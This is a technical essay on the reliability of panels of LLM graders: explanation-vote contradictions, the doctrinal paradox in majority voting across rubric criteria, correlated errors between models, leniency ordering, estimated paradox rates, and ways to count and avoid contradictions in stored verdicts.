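Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, ran a similar audit on five mostly older models, which judged whether more than 1,400 pieces of code met their requirements. Under two prompts that asked for explanations, the audit found 61 outright contradictions for GPT-4o and 147 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they contradicted themselves, GPT-4o usually rejected code that its explanation had defended (93 per cent of cases), while Gemini usually accepted code after describing a defect (88 per cent). Asking for an explanation also changed the verdicts.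 On one set of problems, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2 per cent of correct programs when it answered only yes or no, and 58.5 per cent when it had to explain.

In *The Stability Trap* (2026), graders gave the same verdict on reruns more than 99 per cent of the time, but their reasoning was much less stable. A grader's explanation can point a developer to a possible fault in an answer, but it is weak evidence of what determined the vote.

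### One call for the whole rubric

A grader that receives all the criteria at once can use its verdicts on P and Q when it judges R, particularly if R comes last, because a language model can draw on what it has already written. The evidence suggests that current models can follow a connection rule in these conditions. Pan and colleagues gave models five comparisons between two replies and an explicit rule for combining them. With reasoning switched on and longer outputs allowed, the models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. This task is easier than grading, because the models didn't have to make the comparisons themselves, but the result shows that applying the rule isn't necessarily the hard part.

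Moving from separate calls to one call also changes the verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a comparison from September 2026 in which three models graded the same 5,003 combinations of answer and criterion both ways. The second column below gives the share of verdicts that differed between the two methods, and the third gives the share that changed when the same model graded a sample of whole rubrics again:

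| Grader | Separate calls against whole rubric (per cent) | Whole rubric, run twice (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6 | 12.1 |

Random variation therefore accounts for roughly half of the differences or more. On the sample that the models graded again, changing the method added 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points to the rerun rate, and chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the three increases. Most criteria used a scale with several levels, so a shift of one level counted as a change. On the two benchmarks with yes-or-no criteria, 3.4 to 13.7 per cent of verdicts differed between methods. The comparison counts changed verdicts rather than broken rules, so it can't show whether the whole-rubric verdicts were more coherent.

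Neither method was clearly more accurate. The whole-rubric method was ahead in 13 of 27 comparisons, behind in 11 and level in 3. Its only large gains were on one set of learner essays, where it improved the accuracy of two of the models by about six percentage points. Separate calls cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, although they required five times as many requests.

Long prompts seem to hurt smaller graders more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part of the list, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

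The main objection to grading all criteria in a single call is the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of an answer influences its verdicts on particular criteria. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied this effect using 12 models and 2,377 student essays. The study measured how closely scores on different aspects of an essay moved together after statistically controlling for the essay's quality. Scores from a single call showed a halo effect, and scoring each aspect in a separate call halved it. There was no credible evidence that the effect was larger in AI graders than in trained human raters, although Sunkavalli regards that comparison as unsettled.

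A halo makes both self-contradiction and the doctrinal paradox rarer because it links a grader's mistakes on P and Q. For three consistent graders with an accuracy of 0.8 and an answer that meets both premises, the probability of the paradox falls from 9.8 to 2.8 per cent when the correlation between a grader's mistakes on P and Q rises from 0 to 0.5. However, when an answer meets P but not Q, a grader that always gives both criteria the same verdict must get one of them wrong. Its verdicts always satisfy the rule, but the developer can no longer use them to see which part of the answer needs work.

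Graders can give coherent verdicts without a shared call. If code deduces R from each grader's separate verdicts on P and Q, no grader can contradict itself, and the separate calls still protect against halo. But the middle column of the first table then applies to the panel, and every contradiction is a doctrinal paradox. Compared with giving R its own call at an accuracy of 0.8, deducing R is better for a panel of three but worse for a panel of nine.

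## How AI graders share errors, and what that does to the paradox

List's calculation assumes that graders make mistakes independently. But language models learn from overlapping text, often by similar training methods, and several studies from 2026 found that they tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes usually make the paradox rarer in a small panel, but often only because the panel agrees on a wrong verdict.

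### Nine graders, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine models contains. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the most common human label. The models were wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of the pairs.

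For each model, Kohli recorded a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct label, then calculated the correlation between the lists for each pair of models. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors don't help to predict the other's, and 1 means that both models fail on exactly the same items. The average was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, converts this into an effective number of votes, which is how many independent graders would carry as much information as the panel:

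effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of graders and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. The reasoning is that averaging *k* independent verdicts divides their variance by *k*, while averaging correlated ones divides it only by the smaller number in the formula. For Kohli's panel, this number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Three such graders are worth 1.68 votes and five are worth 1.95. However many graders a developer added at this correlation, the total could not exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

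Kohli's nine models were unanimously right on 290 of the 1,000 pairs and unanimously wrong on 51. Independent graders with the same error rates would be unanimously right on about 29 pairs and unanimously wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority verdict was correct 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent in a simulation with independent votes.

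The result held on other tasks. Two further sets of items gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and a test of choosing the better of two chatbot replies gave 1.99. In all three, the best single model beat the panel. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. Mixing models from different developers did not help much either. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

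Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't fully explain the errors, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people chose the same label.

### Why the errors coincide

Graders can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. For several runs of one model, this accounts for all of the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, let *p* be the probability that a run is right on a given question. Once the question is fixed, the runs are independent, so their errors are correlated only to the extent that *p* varies from question to question:

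*φ* = variance of *p* / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)),

where *p̄* is the average of *p*. Adding runs moves the vote towards the answer that the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on mathematics and science questions with 13 models and up to 30 runs. The chance that at least one run was right rose by 5 to 20 percentage points, but voting captured almost none of that gain.

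Difficulty seemed to matter much less in Kohli's panel of different models. Grouping the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the simulated accuracy of independent votes. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to which items are hard for models. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared eight people with 17 fairly small open models, all rating the same 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. For each summary and quality, they calculated how far the ratings strayed from what the summary's overall standard and each rater's strictness would predict. The correlation between the human and model figures was only 0.145. Models had particular trouble judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, while people had more trouble judging whether it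 was coherent. Difficulty could therefore still account for much of the correlation between Kohli's models, if the items that are hard for them are ones that people find easy.

### Shared errors in rubric grading

Kohli's task was simpler than applying a rubric, and several of the models are now old. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* provides newer evidence from rubrics. The study tested three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked what the language models had answered. Of the language models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0 per cent) repeated Jev's mistake, compared with the 50.3 per cent that the researchers calculated for independent errors. More expensive models from the same three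 companies repeated Jev's mistake in 94.8 per cent of their verdicts.

Confident errors are an extreme sample, and they include disputed cases. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed about 62. Across all of Jev's errors on the graded scales, repetition was still 19 to 34 percentage points above chance on six sets and 9 points above chance on the seventh. Jev's different design evidently did not give it very different weaknesses.

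Agreement within a panel seems more trustworthy on some criteria than on others. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models grade answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and compared them with three human raters per answer. On whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.356, almost the same as the 0.357 between two people, but the correlation between a model and a person was only 0.207. On whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements, the correlation between a model and a person rose to 0.418, close to the 0.474 between two people. A panel's agreement is therefore better evidence of a correct grade on a criterion such as "gives three examples" than on one such as "sounds natural".

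### How a correlation of 0.39 can affect the paradox

Kohli's models answered one question about each pair of sentences, so the 0.39 describes how often graders fail together on a single criterion. The paradox also depends on how their mistakes are distributed across P and Q. The next table shows four possibilities for consistent graders with an average accuracy of 0.8, judging answers that meet both premises. "Consistent but wrong" means that the panel's verdicts satisfy the connection rule, but the panel rejects R and at least one premise. All figures are percentages.

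| How mistakes coincide | Paradox, 3 graders | Consistent but wrong, 3 graders | Paradox, 9 graders | Consistent but wrong, 9 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.8 | 19.7 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| All graders return the same verdict set on 39% of answers | 6.0 | 26.1 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| All graders have the same weak spot | 1.9 | 24.1 | 0.7 | 24.3 |
| Each grader's own mistakes on P and Q go together | 4.0 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

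**Identical verdict sets.** In the second row, the graders give identical verdicts on 39 per cent of answers, as if they had copied one another, and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two graders' errors on a criterion is therefore 0.39. Identical verdict sets can't produce the paradox, so its probability is multiplied by 1 − 0.39 and falls from 9.8 to 6.0 per cent. The same factor applies to any rubric and any size of panel. For three graders with an accuracy of 0.9 and an answer that meets ten premises, the probability falls from 47.3 to 28.8 per cent.

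Correlation can also arise because the graders' accuracy varies from answer to answer. Suppose their accuracy is 0.95 on the easy half of the answers and 0.55 on the hard half, and they make mistakes independently on each answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula then gives a correlation of 0.21. A panel of three produces the paradox on 1.2 per cent of the easy answers and 11.1 per cent of the hard ones, or 6.2 per cent overall. If accuracy were 0.75, the average of the two, on every answer, the rate would be 11.9 per cent, so varying difficulty roughly halves it.

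With nine graders, the paradox is less common on the mixed answers (14.2 per cent) than on the uniform ones (25.4 per cent), but with 51 graders it is more common on the mixed answers (about 29 per cent against 18). As the panel grows further, the rate approaches one half for the mixed answers and zero for the uniform ones. This is because the graders' accuracy on the uniform answers, 0.75, is above List's threshold of 0.707 for two premises, while their accuracy on the hard half of the mixed answers, 0.55, is below it.

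These figures apply when P and Q are hard on the same answers. If each criterion is instead hard on half of the answers, independently of the other, the rate for three graders is 4.9 per cent and the limit is one quarter, because only a quarter of answers are hard on both criteria.

Graders may share a weak spot, a set of answers on which they are wrong more often than right. These might include correct answers that contradict a popular misconception. In the third row of the table, accuracy is 0.95 on three quarters of answers and 0.35 on the rest, which gives an average of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.42. The paradox nearly disappears because, on the difficult answers, the panel usually rejects at least one premise and also rejects R.

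This panel contradicts itself far less often than one whose graders make independent mistakes, but it is less reliable. With nine graders, at least one of its verdicts is wrong on 25.0 per cent of answers, compared with 18.9 per cent for the independent panel. Most of the independent panel's failures are contradictions, which a developer can detect. Premise-based voting would also correct all of these contradictions, because the answer meets both premises and both won their votes. When the panel is consistent but wrong, premise-based and conclusion-based voting both fail the answer, and a developer can't detect the error from the verdicts.

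In Kohli's experiment, all nine models chose the same label on 319 pairs of sentences, and that label was wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases. Independent models of the same quality would almost never all choose the same wrong label. When consistent graders are unanimous, the panel's verdicts can't be contradictory, so a developer who reviews only answers with contradictory verdicts would miss these errors.

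**Mistakes on both premises.** In the last row of the table, the graders are independent of one another, but a grader that is wrong about P is more likely to be wrong about Q. If the correlation between its two mistakes is *ρ*, the probability that it accepts both premises rises to *c*² + *ρc*(1 − *c*), and the probability that it accepts only P falls to (1 − *ρ*)*c*(1 − *c*), as does the probability that it accepts only Q. The three-grader formula becomes

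probability of the paradox = 6 × (*c*² + *ρc*(1 − *c*)) × (1 − *ρ*)² × *c*²(1 − *c*)².

The factor (1 − *ρ*)² appears because two of the graders must each be right about one premise and wrong about the other. At *ρ* = 0.39, the probability falls from 9.8 to 4.0 per cent, in line with List's remark about such dependence. The panel is also slightly more accurate overall, because each grader is now right about R 70 per cent of the time instead of 64.

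The effective number of votes therefore can't replace the number of graders in List's formula. The panels in the second and third rows have similar correlations between graders, and the effective number of votes is about two for nine graders in either. Yet one panel produces the paradox on 9.2 per cent of answers and the other on 0.7 per cent. In the last row, the effective number of votes on each criterion is nine, but the paradox is still much rarer than in the first row.

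### Graders in a line

Majority verdicts can also stay consistent when graders disagree, if the disagreement has a structure that List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. A set of verdicts has this structure if we can arrange the graders in a line so that, for every criterion, all the graders who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The dividing point and the accepting side may differ between criteria.

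Here is a panel that meets the condition:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | no | no | no |
| Middle grader | yes | no | no |
| Lenient grader | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

List proves that in every aligned panel with an odd number of graders, the majority's verdicts match the middle grader's. For each criterion, the graders who accept it form an unbroken block from one end of the line, and those who reject it form a block from the other end. The majority block contains more than half the graders, so it includes the middle one. The panel therefore adopts the middle grader's complete set of verdicts, and if that grader obeyed the connection rule, so does the panel. The proof works for any connection rule and any number of premises.

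The three graders in the opening example can't form such a line. Only Grader 3 rejects P, only Grader 2 rejects Q, and only Grader 1 accepts R, so each of them would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

Alignment guarantees consistency, but a panel can be consistent without it. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2010) introduces several other conditions, some of which don't involve ordering the graders at all. For two premises and an "and" rule, majority votes are consistent if at least one of the verdict sets "both", "only P" and "only Q" is absent from the panel. For instance, if nobody accepts only Q, everyone who accepts Q also accepts the conclusion R, so a majority for Q is also a majority for R.

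### Does leniency put graders in a line?

Leniency is the most obvious way to order AI graders. Suppose each grader accepts a criterion if the strength of the evidence for it exceeds that grader's own fixed standard. A lenient grader then accepts everything a stricter one accepts, and perhaps more. If graders differ only in leniency, they are always aligned and the paradox can't occur.

Such a panel would also be consistent under a quota other than a majority, provided every criterion had the same quota. For example, requiring two thirds of the votes would select the verdicts of a stricter grader further along the line. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves more generally that the middle position gives consistent verdicts for every aligned panel with an odd number of members, while other positions generally do so only if the order runs the same way on every criterion.

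AI graders differ greatly in leniency. Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest model was 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, whereas two trained human raters differed by about 1 per cent.

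But in Sunkavalli's analysis of the Portuguese scores, differences in average strictness account for only 42 per cent of the variance that comes from the graders. Most of the rest is disagreement about particular essays, such as one model marking an essay down more than its usual strictness would predict, and about a fifth is variation between runs of the same model.

A modest amount of such variation is enough to undo the benefit of alignment. Suppose three graders have probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 of accepting a premise that the answer meets, and all their verdicts are independent. The middle grader will sometimes reject a premise that the strictest one accepts. The paradox then occurs on 8.6 per cent of answers that meet both premises, only slightly below the 9.8 per cent for three graders who each accept with probability 0.80. Differences in average leniency make the paradox much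 rarer only if the graders apply their standards with little noise.

The order would also have to be the same for every criterion in the rubric. We could describe Grader 2 in the opening example as strict about completeness and Grader 3 as strict about evidence, and that difference causes the paradox. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026), a philosophical paper that applies judgment aggregation to vague language, says that different ways of drawing the boundary of one vague word may fit a single order. But it calls such alignment "a very demanding condition" and says there is no reason to expect it when several vague words are involved, as they are in a rubric with criteria such as "clear", "complete" and "well supported".

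Sunkavalli's results suggest that the order of models from most lenient to strictest isn't very stable, even for overall scores. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the order almost unchanged, but rewording the English one changed it considerably. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient model on the Portuguese essays, was the second strictest of 11 on one of the English sets. An update could also change a model's place in the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than version 4.5 had.

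Developers sometimes correct for leniency by comparing a grader's scores with human ones and adding the average difference. When Sunkavalli did this with 100 essays, the models' typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. The correction is worthwhile for accuracy, but developers shouldn't expect it to make the panel's verdicts more consistent. It removes differences in leniency, which can't cause the paradox on their own, but leaves the disagreements about particular essays that can.

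When graders are aligned, the panel is only as accurate as its middle grader. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 models were stricter than the human markers on the Portuguese essays, and the two in the middle were 63 and 101 points too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar tendency in newer models. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than people did. On one set of learner essays, people chose the top two levels in 36.3 per cent of their verdicts, while none of these graders did so in more than 4.2 per cent. If only those two levels counted as a pass, a panel of such graders would fail many good essays even though its verdicts were consistent.

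## How often it happens: counts and estimates

No study appears to have counted how often the doctrinal paradox occurs in panels of AI graders. The best substitute is the rate at which graders disagree on single criteria, which several studies report. For a rule with two premises, those rates suggest that the paradox occurs in about 0.3 to 7 per cent of answers. The estimate depends heavily on whether it is usually the same grader that disagrees.

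### Why nobody has a count

List gives two reasons why the paradox might seem absent in practice. The vote patterns that cause it may be rare, or groups may use procedures that conceal it. A panel that votes only on the premises, or only on the conclusion, never contradicts itself, even if its graders divide exactly as in the opening example. Published scores from such a panel therefore don't show how often its graders divide this way, which can only be determined from each grader's verdicts.

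Several research groups have suitable records. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft test in which chatbots answer 120 professional questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Three AI graders check each answer for about 45 facts, and a majority vote decides whether each fact is present. The graders returned more than 400,000 verdicts across three chatbots, with nine grading runs for each. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, has 168,383 sets of scores from three graders and keeps each grader's output. Its researchers used these scores to measure how much the results would change if they took the mean of the three scores instead of the median.

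Scores need a slightly different consistency test from yes-or-no verdicts. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. DLawBench calculates some of its scores from component scores, so counting inconsistencies there would mean comparing the median of each calculated score with the score calculated from the component medians.

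*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) comes closest to providing the necessary record. Han and Kim asked five graders for a verdict on every part of a rubric and for an overall score. However, no fixed rule linked the parts to the overall score, so a clash between the two would not necessarily be a doctrinal paradox.

### Courts and ballots

The paradox has occurred in human groups, but these examples don't show how often it happens. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) cites the US Supreme Court case Arizona v. Fulminante. Five of the nine justices considered the defendant's confession coerced, and five thought that its use at his trial was not harmless, but only four held both views. The court decided issue by issue, and the defendant won a new trial. One justice did not think the confession was coerced but accepted the majority's finding on that issue and voted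 for a new trial, so the vote on the result did not reveal the inconsistency.

Legal scholars have also identified eleven Supreme Court decisions before 2010 that involve a related paradox about precedent. The list shows that such paradoxes occur, but calculating a rate would also require the number of cases in which they could have occurred. Judges also discuss cases with each other and may change their votes to avoid an awkward result, which graders in separate calls can't do.

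The 1990 California ballot described earlier provides no rate either. Less than 6 per cent of the sampled voters supported the winning combination, under half of the 12.5 per cent that an even spread across the eight possible combinations would have given. But the three measures were not premises for any conclusion and nobody voted on the combination, so the result isn't a doctrinal paradox. The total vote for each measure could not have shown how few people supported the combination, because that depends on how each person voted on all three.

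*Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2012) gives a probability of less than 2 per cent that an agent becomes inconsistent after averaging its opinions with those of similar agents. This figure can't be applied to rubrics. In the paper's model, an opinion is a list of the situations an agent considers possible, and an agent becomes inconsistent only if averaging rules out every situation. The agents start with about half the situations open, whereas a grader that gives a definite verdict on every criterion leaves only one open. Adding issues also makes inconsistency less likely in the model, because there are more situations to rule out, but adding premises to a rubric generally creates more opportunities for the paradox.

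### An estimate from two graders

Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three AI research tools on 65 questions. The two graders disagreed in 600 of 2,793 cases, or 21.5 per cent. If we assume that every pair of graders on a panel of three would disagree at this rate, we can estimate how the panel would divide.

When three graders split two to one, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The share of criteria on which the panel splits is therefore

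3 × 21.5 / 2 = 32 per cent.

When two premises, P and Q, are joined by "and", the paradox occurs only if the panel votes two to one for each premise, with a different grader dissenting each time. The panel must therefore split on both premises, so the paradox can't occur on more than 32 per cent of answers. This limit holds however the splits on P and Q are related.

A more useful estimate requires three further assumptions:

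- every grader obeys the connection rule;
- a split on P makes a split on Q neither more nor less likely;
- each grader is equally likely to be the one that says "no".

Let *s* be the share of criteria on which the panel splits two to one for "yes". Both premises split this way on *s*² of answers, and the two dissenters are different graders two times in three. So

probability of the paradox = (2/3) × *s*².

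If half of all splits favour "yes", *s* is 16 per cent and the paradox occurs on 1.7 per cent of answers. If all splits do, *s* is 32 per cent and the rate is 6.9 per cent. The higher rate is more appropriate for very good answers, where a split usually means that one grader has wrongly said "no". As a check, independent graders with an accuracy of 0.88 would also agree 78.5 per cent of the time, and under List's model the paradox would occur on 5.3 per cent of the answers that meet both premises.

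The estimate is sensitive to the level of agreement because it depends on the square of *s*. Rao and Callison-Burch's graders agreed 82.9 per cent of the time on the weakest tool's reports, which gives estimates of 1.1 and 4.4 per cent. They agreed only 75.4 per cent of the time on the highest-scoring tool's reports, which raises the estimates to 2.3 and 9.1 per cent. The estimate also varies with the type of criterion, because the graders disagreed on 27.9 per cent of criteria that required critical analysis but on about 15 per cent of those that required a list.

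These rubrics have an average of 14.3 criteria, and a report's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. They contain no "and" rule, so the estimates describe what might happen if a developer linked two such criteria and added a third grader of the same kind.

### When the same grader keeps dissenting

In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked it unmet. If one grader on a panel is unusually strict, it will often be the dissenter on both premises. The other two graders then accept P, Q and R, so there is no paradox. Assuming that dissent is evenly spread therefore probably makes the estimates too high.

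The Microsoft panel shows how large this effect can be. Its graders were GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude and GPT disagreed on 11.1 per cent of facts, GPT and Gemini on 14.0 per cent, and Claude and Gemini on 22.0 per cent. The panel split on half the sum of these figures, or 23.6 per cent of facts. Subtracting one pair's disagreement rate from this total gives the share on which the third grader disagreed with both others. This was about 12.5 per cent for Gemini, 9.6 per cent for Claude and 1.6 per cent for GPT.

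Shaik and colleagues also report that Claude answered "yes" 63.5 per cent of the time, GPT 53.6 per cent and Gemini 41.7 per cent. The gap between Claude and Gemini is 21.8 points, almost as large as the 22.0 per cent of facts on which they disagreed, so Gemini almost never accepted a fact that Claude rejected. The same reasoning for the other pairs shows that Gemini alone answered "no" on about 12.4 per cent of facts, GPT alone on about 1 per cent, and Claude alone on at most 0.1 per cent.

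If splits are independent across criteria, this panel would produce the paradox on 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of answers graded on two premises. With the same number of splits but dissent spread evenly among the graders, the rate would be 1.2 per cent, at least four times as high.

This is close to the arrangement in which graders are ordered from strict to lenient, since about 98 per cent of the panel's verdicts fit the order Gemini, GPT, Claude. But the graders had an unusually narrow task. They only had to decide whether an answer stated a particular fact, without checking the source file or judging quality. On criteria such as "clear" or "well argued", the strictest grader could easily change from one criterion to the next, and the even-spread estimate might then be more accurate or even too low. If one grader always dissented on P and another always dissented on Q, every pair of two-to-one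 splits for "yes" would be a paradox, and the factor of 2/3 in the formula would be 1.

### When some answers are harder than others

The formula also assumes that splits on P and Q are unrelated, but an ambiguous or poorly written answer may divide the panel on several criteria at once. Suppose the panel never splits on the clearest half of the answers and splits twice as often as before on the rest. The overall split rate is still 32 per cent, but the estimated rates of inconsistency double from 1.7 and 6.9 per cent to 3.5 and 13.9 per cent. If all the splits fell on the same 32 per cent of answers, for both premises and always in favour of "yes", the panel would be inconsistent on 21.5 per cent of answers. It would reach the limit of 32 per cent only if the dissenters on P and Q were also different graders every time.

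This is consistent with the earlier result that shared errors usually make the paradox rarer in a small panel, because that comparison held the graders' accuracy fixed. Graders who err together, as Kohli's nine models did, split less often, and a measured agreement rate already includes that effect. Here the number of splits is fixed, and concentrating them on fewer answers makes the panel more likely to split on both P and Q.

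Developers can also change the number of splits by rewriting the rubric. In Han and Kim's experiment, a model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which five graders disagreed most. On news summaries, the graders' agreement score (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not measurably change. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' criteria. A clearer rubric could therefore reduce the paradox without making the panel more accurate, so a low rate of the paradox doesn't by itself show that the panel grades well.

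### Longer rubrics

Under an all-or-nothing rule, the paradox can occur only on answers for which the panel accepts every criterion. Its overall rate is therefore the share of such answers multiplied by the chance of the paradox within that group. The next table gives estimates of that chance, in per cent, for three graders.

| Criteria, all required | Dissent spread evenly, panel splits on 32% of criteria | Microsoft panel |
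|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 39 | 6 |
| 10 | 77 | 16 |
| 14 | 91 | 23 |

For the first column, let *s* again be the share of criteria with a single "no", and assume that the panel is unanimous for "yes" on the rest. There is no paradox if at least two graders accept everything, which means that at most one grader has said "no" to anything. With *k* criteria, the chance of the paradox is

1 − 3(1 − 2*s*/3)*ᵏ* + 2(1 − *s*)*ᵏ*.

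The second column uses the individual rates for Gemini, GPT and Claude on facts that the panel accepted. These rates come from small differences between rounded figures, so the results are approximate. Among accepted facts, the Microsoft panel splits 25 per cent of the time rather than 32, but that explains only a small part of the gap between the columns. If the panel's dissent were evenly spread, the figure for ten criteria would be about 62 per cent instead of 16.

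Even if the graders' order of strictness is stable, a longer rubric makes it more likely that the middle grader will reject a criterion that the strictest one accepts. With ten criteria, Gemini is almost certain to reject at least one, so the paradox occurs if GPT or Claude rejects just one criterion that the other two graders accept. With 45 criteria, the average for the Microsoft test, the same calculation gives a paradox in more than half of the answers that the panel accepts on every criterion.

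Answers that a panel accepts on every criterion may be scarce. If they make up one answer in ten, the paradox would affect 7.7 per cent of all answers judged on ten criteria when dissent is evenly spread, and 1.6 per cent for the Microsoft panel. But these are the answers that pass under premise-based voting, so many of the passes in a developer's reported pass rate would be in dispute. In the first column, a majority of the graders would have failed about three quarters of the answers that passed.

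### Counting the paradox in stored verdicts

A developer with a log of past gradings can count the contradictions instead of relying on these estimates. The developer first writes down every connection rule, including pass marks and definitions of success that appear only in the scoring code. Doing this before looking at the verdicts prevents the developer from choosing rules because they produce contradictions.

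The log must record each grader's verdict on each criterion of each answer, because vote totals alone can't show whether the majority verdicts are consistent. If P and Q each pass by two votes to one, R also passes if the same grader rejected both, but fails if different graders rejected them. The developer should also keep "cannot assess" and missing verdicts separate from "no". In the chemistry exams that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 13 answers to one question had full marks although the records showed every criterion as unmet. The human graders had given these answers a single overall mark and had not filled in the criteria. Counting those blanks as "no" would make all 13 look like contradictions.

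Next, the developer checks each grader's verdicts against the connection rule and lists in a separate column the answers on which any grader's verdicts were inconsistent. Discarding these answers would bias the result, since graders are probably inconsistent more often on difficult answers, which are also the ones that divide a panel. A second count can include them by deducing R from each grader's verdicts on the premises. This count also works when the graders never voted on R, as in the Microsoft test.

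Several connection rules may apply to one answer, so the report should give both the share of answers with at least one paradox and the rate for each rule. For an "and" rule, it should also give the rate among answers whose premises all passed. Without that figure, a panel could appear consistent merely because it graded poor answers.

Results should be reported separately for each panel size and rubric length, because the rate of inconsistency depends heavily on both. When five graders have scored each answer, their scores can be grouped into ten different panels of three, so panels of three and five can be compared on the same answers. Because the ten panels share members, they provide much less information than ten panels with no graders in common.

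To interpret the count, the developer can compare it with a shuffled version of the log. The shuffle randomly reassigns the verdicts on each criterion among the graders of the same answer, then deduces R again. This keeps every vote total on the premises the same but removes any tendency for the same grader to dissent repeatedly. With three graders and two premises, the developer doesn't need a simulation, because the expected number of paradoxes is two thirds of the answers on which both premises passed by two votes to one. A real count well below this number points to a strict grader or a halo effect, and one well above it suggests that different graders are strict about different criteria.

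The other shuffle works when many answers share one rubric. For P and Q separately, it moves each answer's three verdicts, kept together, to a randomly chosen answer. This removes the effect of difficult answers while preserving each grader's habits. If the real log contains more paradoxes than the shuffled log, the splits are probably concentrated on particular answers.

The paradox may occur even if a sample contains no cases of it. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a sample of 300 answers would contain no cases about 5 per cent of the time. In general, finding no cases in *n* answers rules out only rates above roughly 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For a panel like Microsoft's, with an expected rate of 0.3 per cent for two premises, a developer would need about 1,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

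These must be different answers. Grading one answer three times does not triple the sample, because the same difficulties come up each time. Shaik and colleagues similarly have nine grading runs for each chatbot, but calculate the uncertainty of their scores from the three sets of answers those runs graded.

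## Ways of combining verdicts that stay consistent

A developer who finds contradictions in a grading log can remove them by changing how the panel combines its verdicts. Several methods always satisfy the connection rule, but each gives up some attractive feature of per-criterion majority voting. List and Pettit's 2002 impossibility theorem shows that no consistent method can keep all of these features.

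### The impossibility theorem

The theorem applies to any panel of two or more graders and any rubric with two independent criteria and a third that is met exactly when both of them are. P, Q and R in the opening example form such a rubric. List and Pettit proved that no method of combining verdicts satisfies all of these conditions:

- The method works for every combination of consistent verdict sets that the graders might return.
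- The panel reaches a verdict on every criterion, and its verdicts obey the connection rule.
- All graders count equally, so the result stays the same if two graders exchange their verdict sets.
- All criteria count equally and separately. The panel's verdict on a criterion depends only on the graders' verdicts on that criterion, and the same votes are enough to establish any verdict, whether it is "P is met" or "R is unmet".

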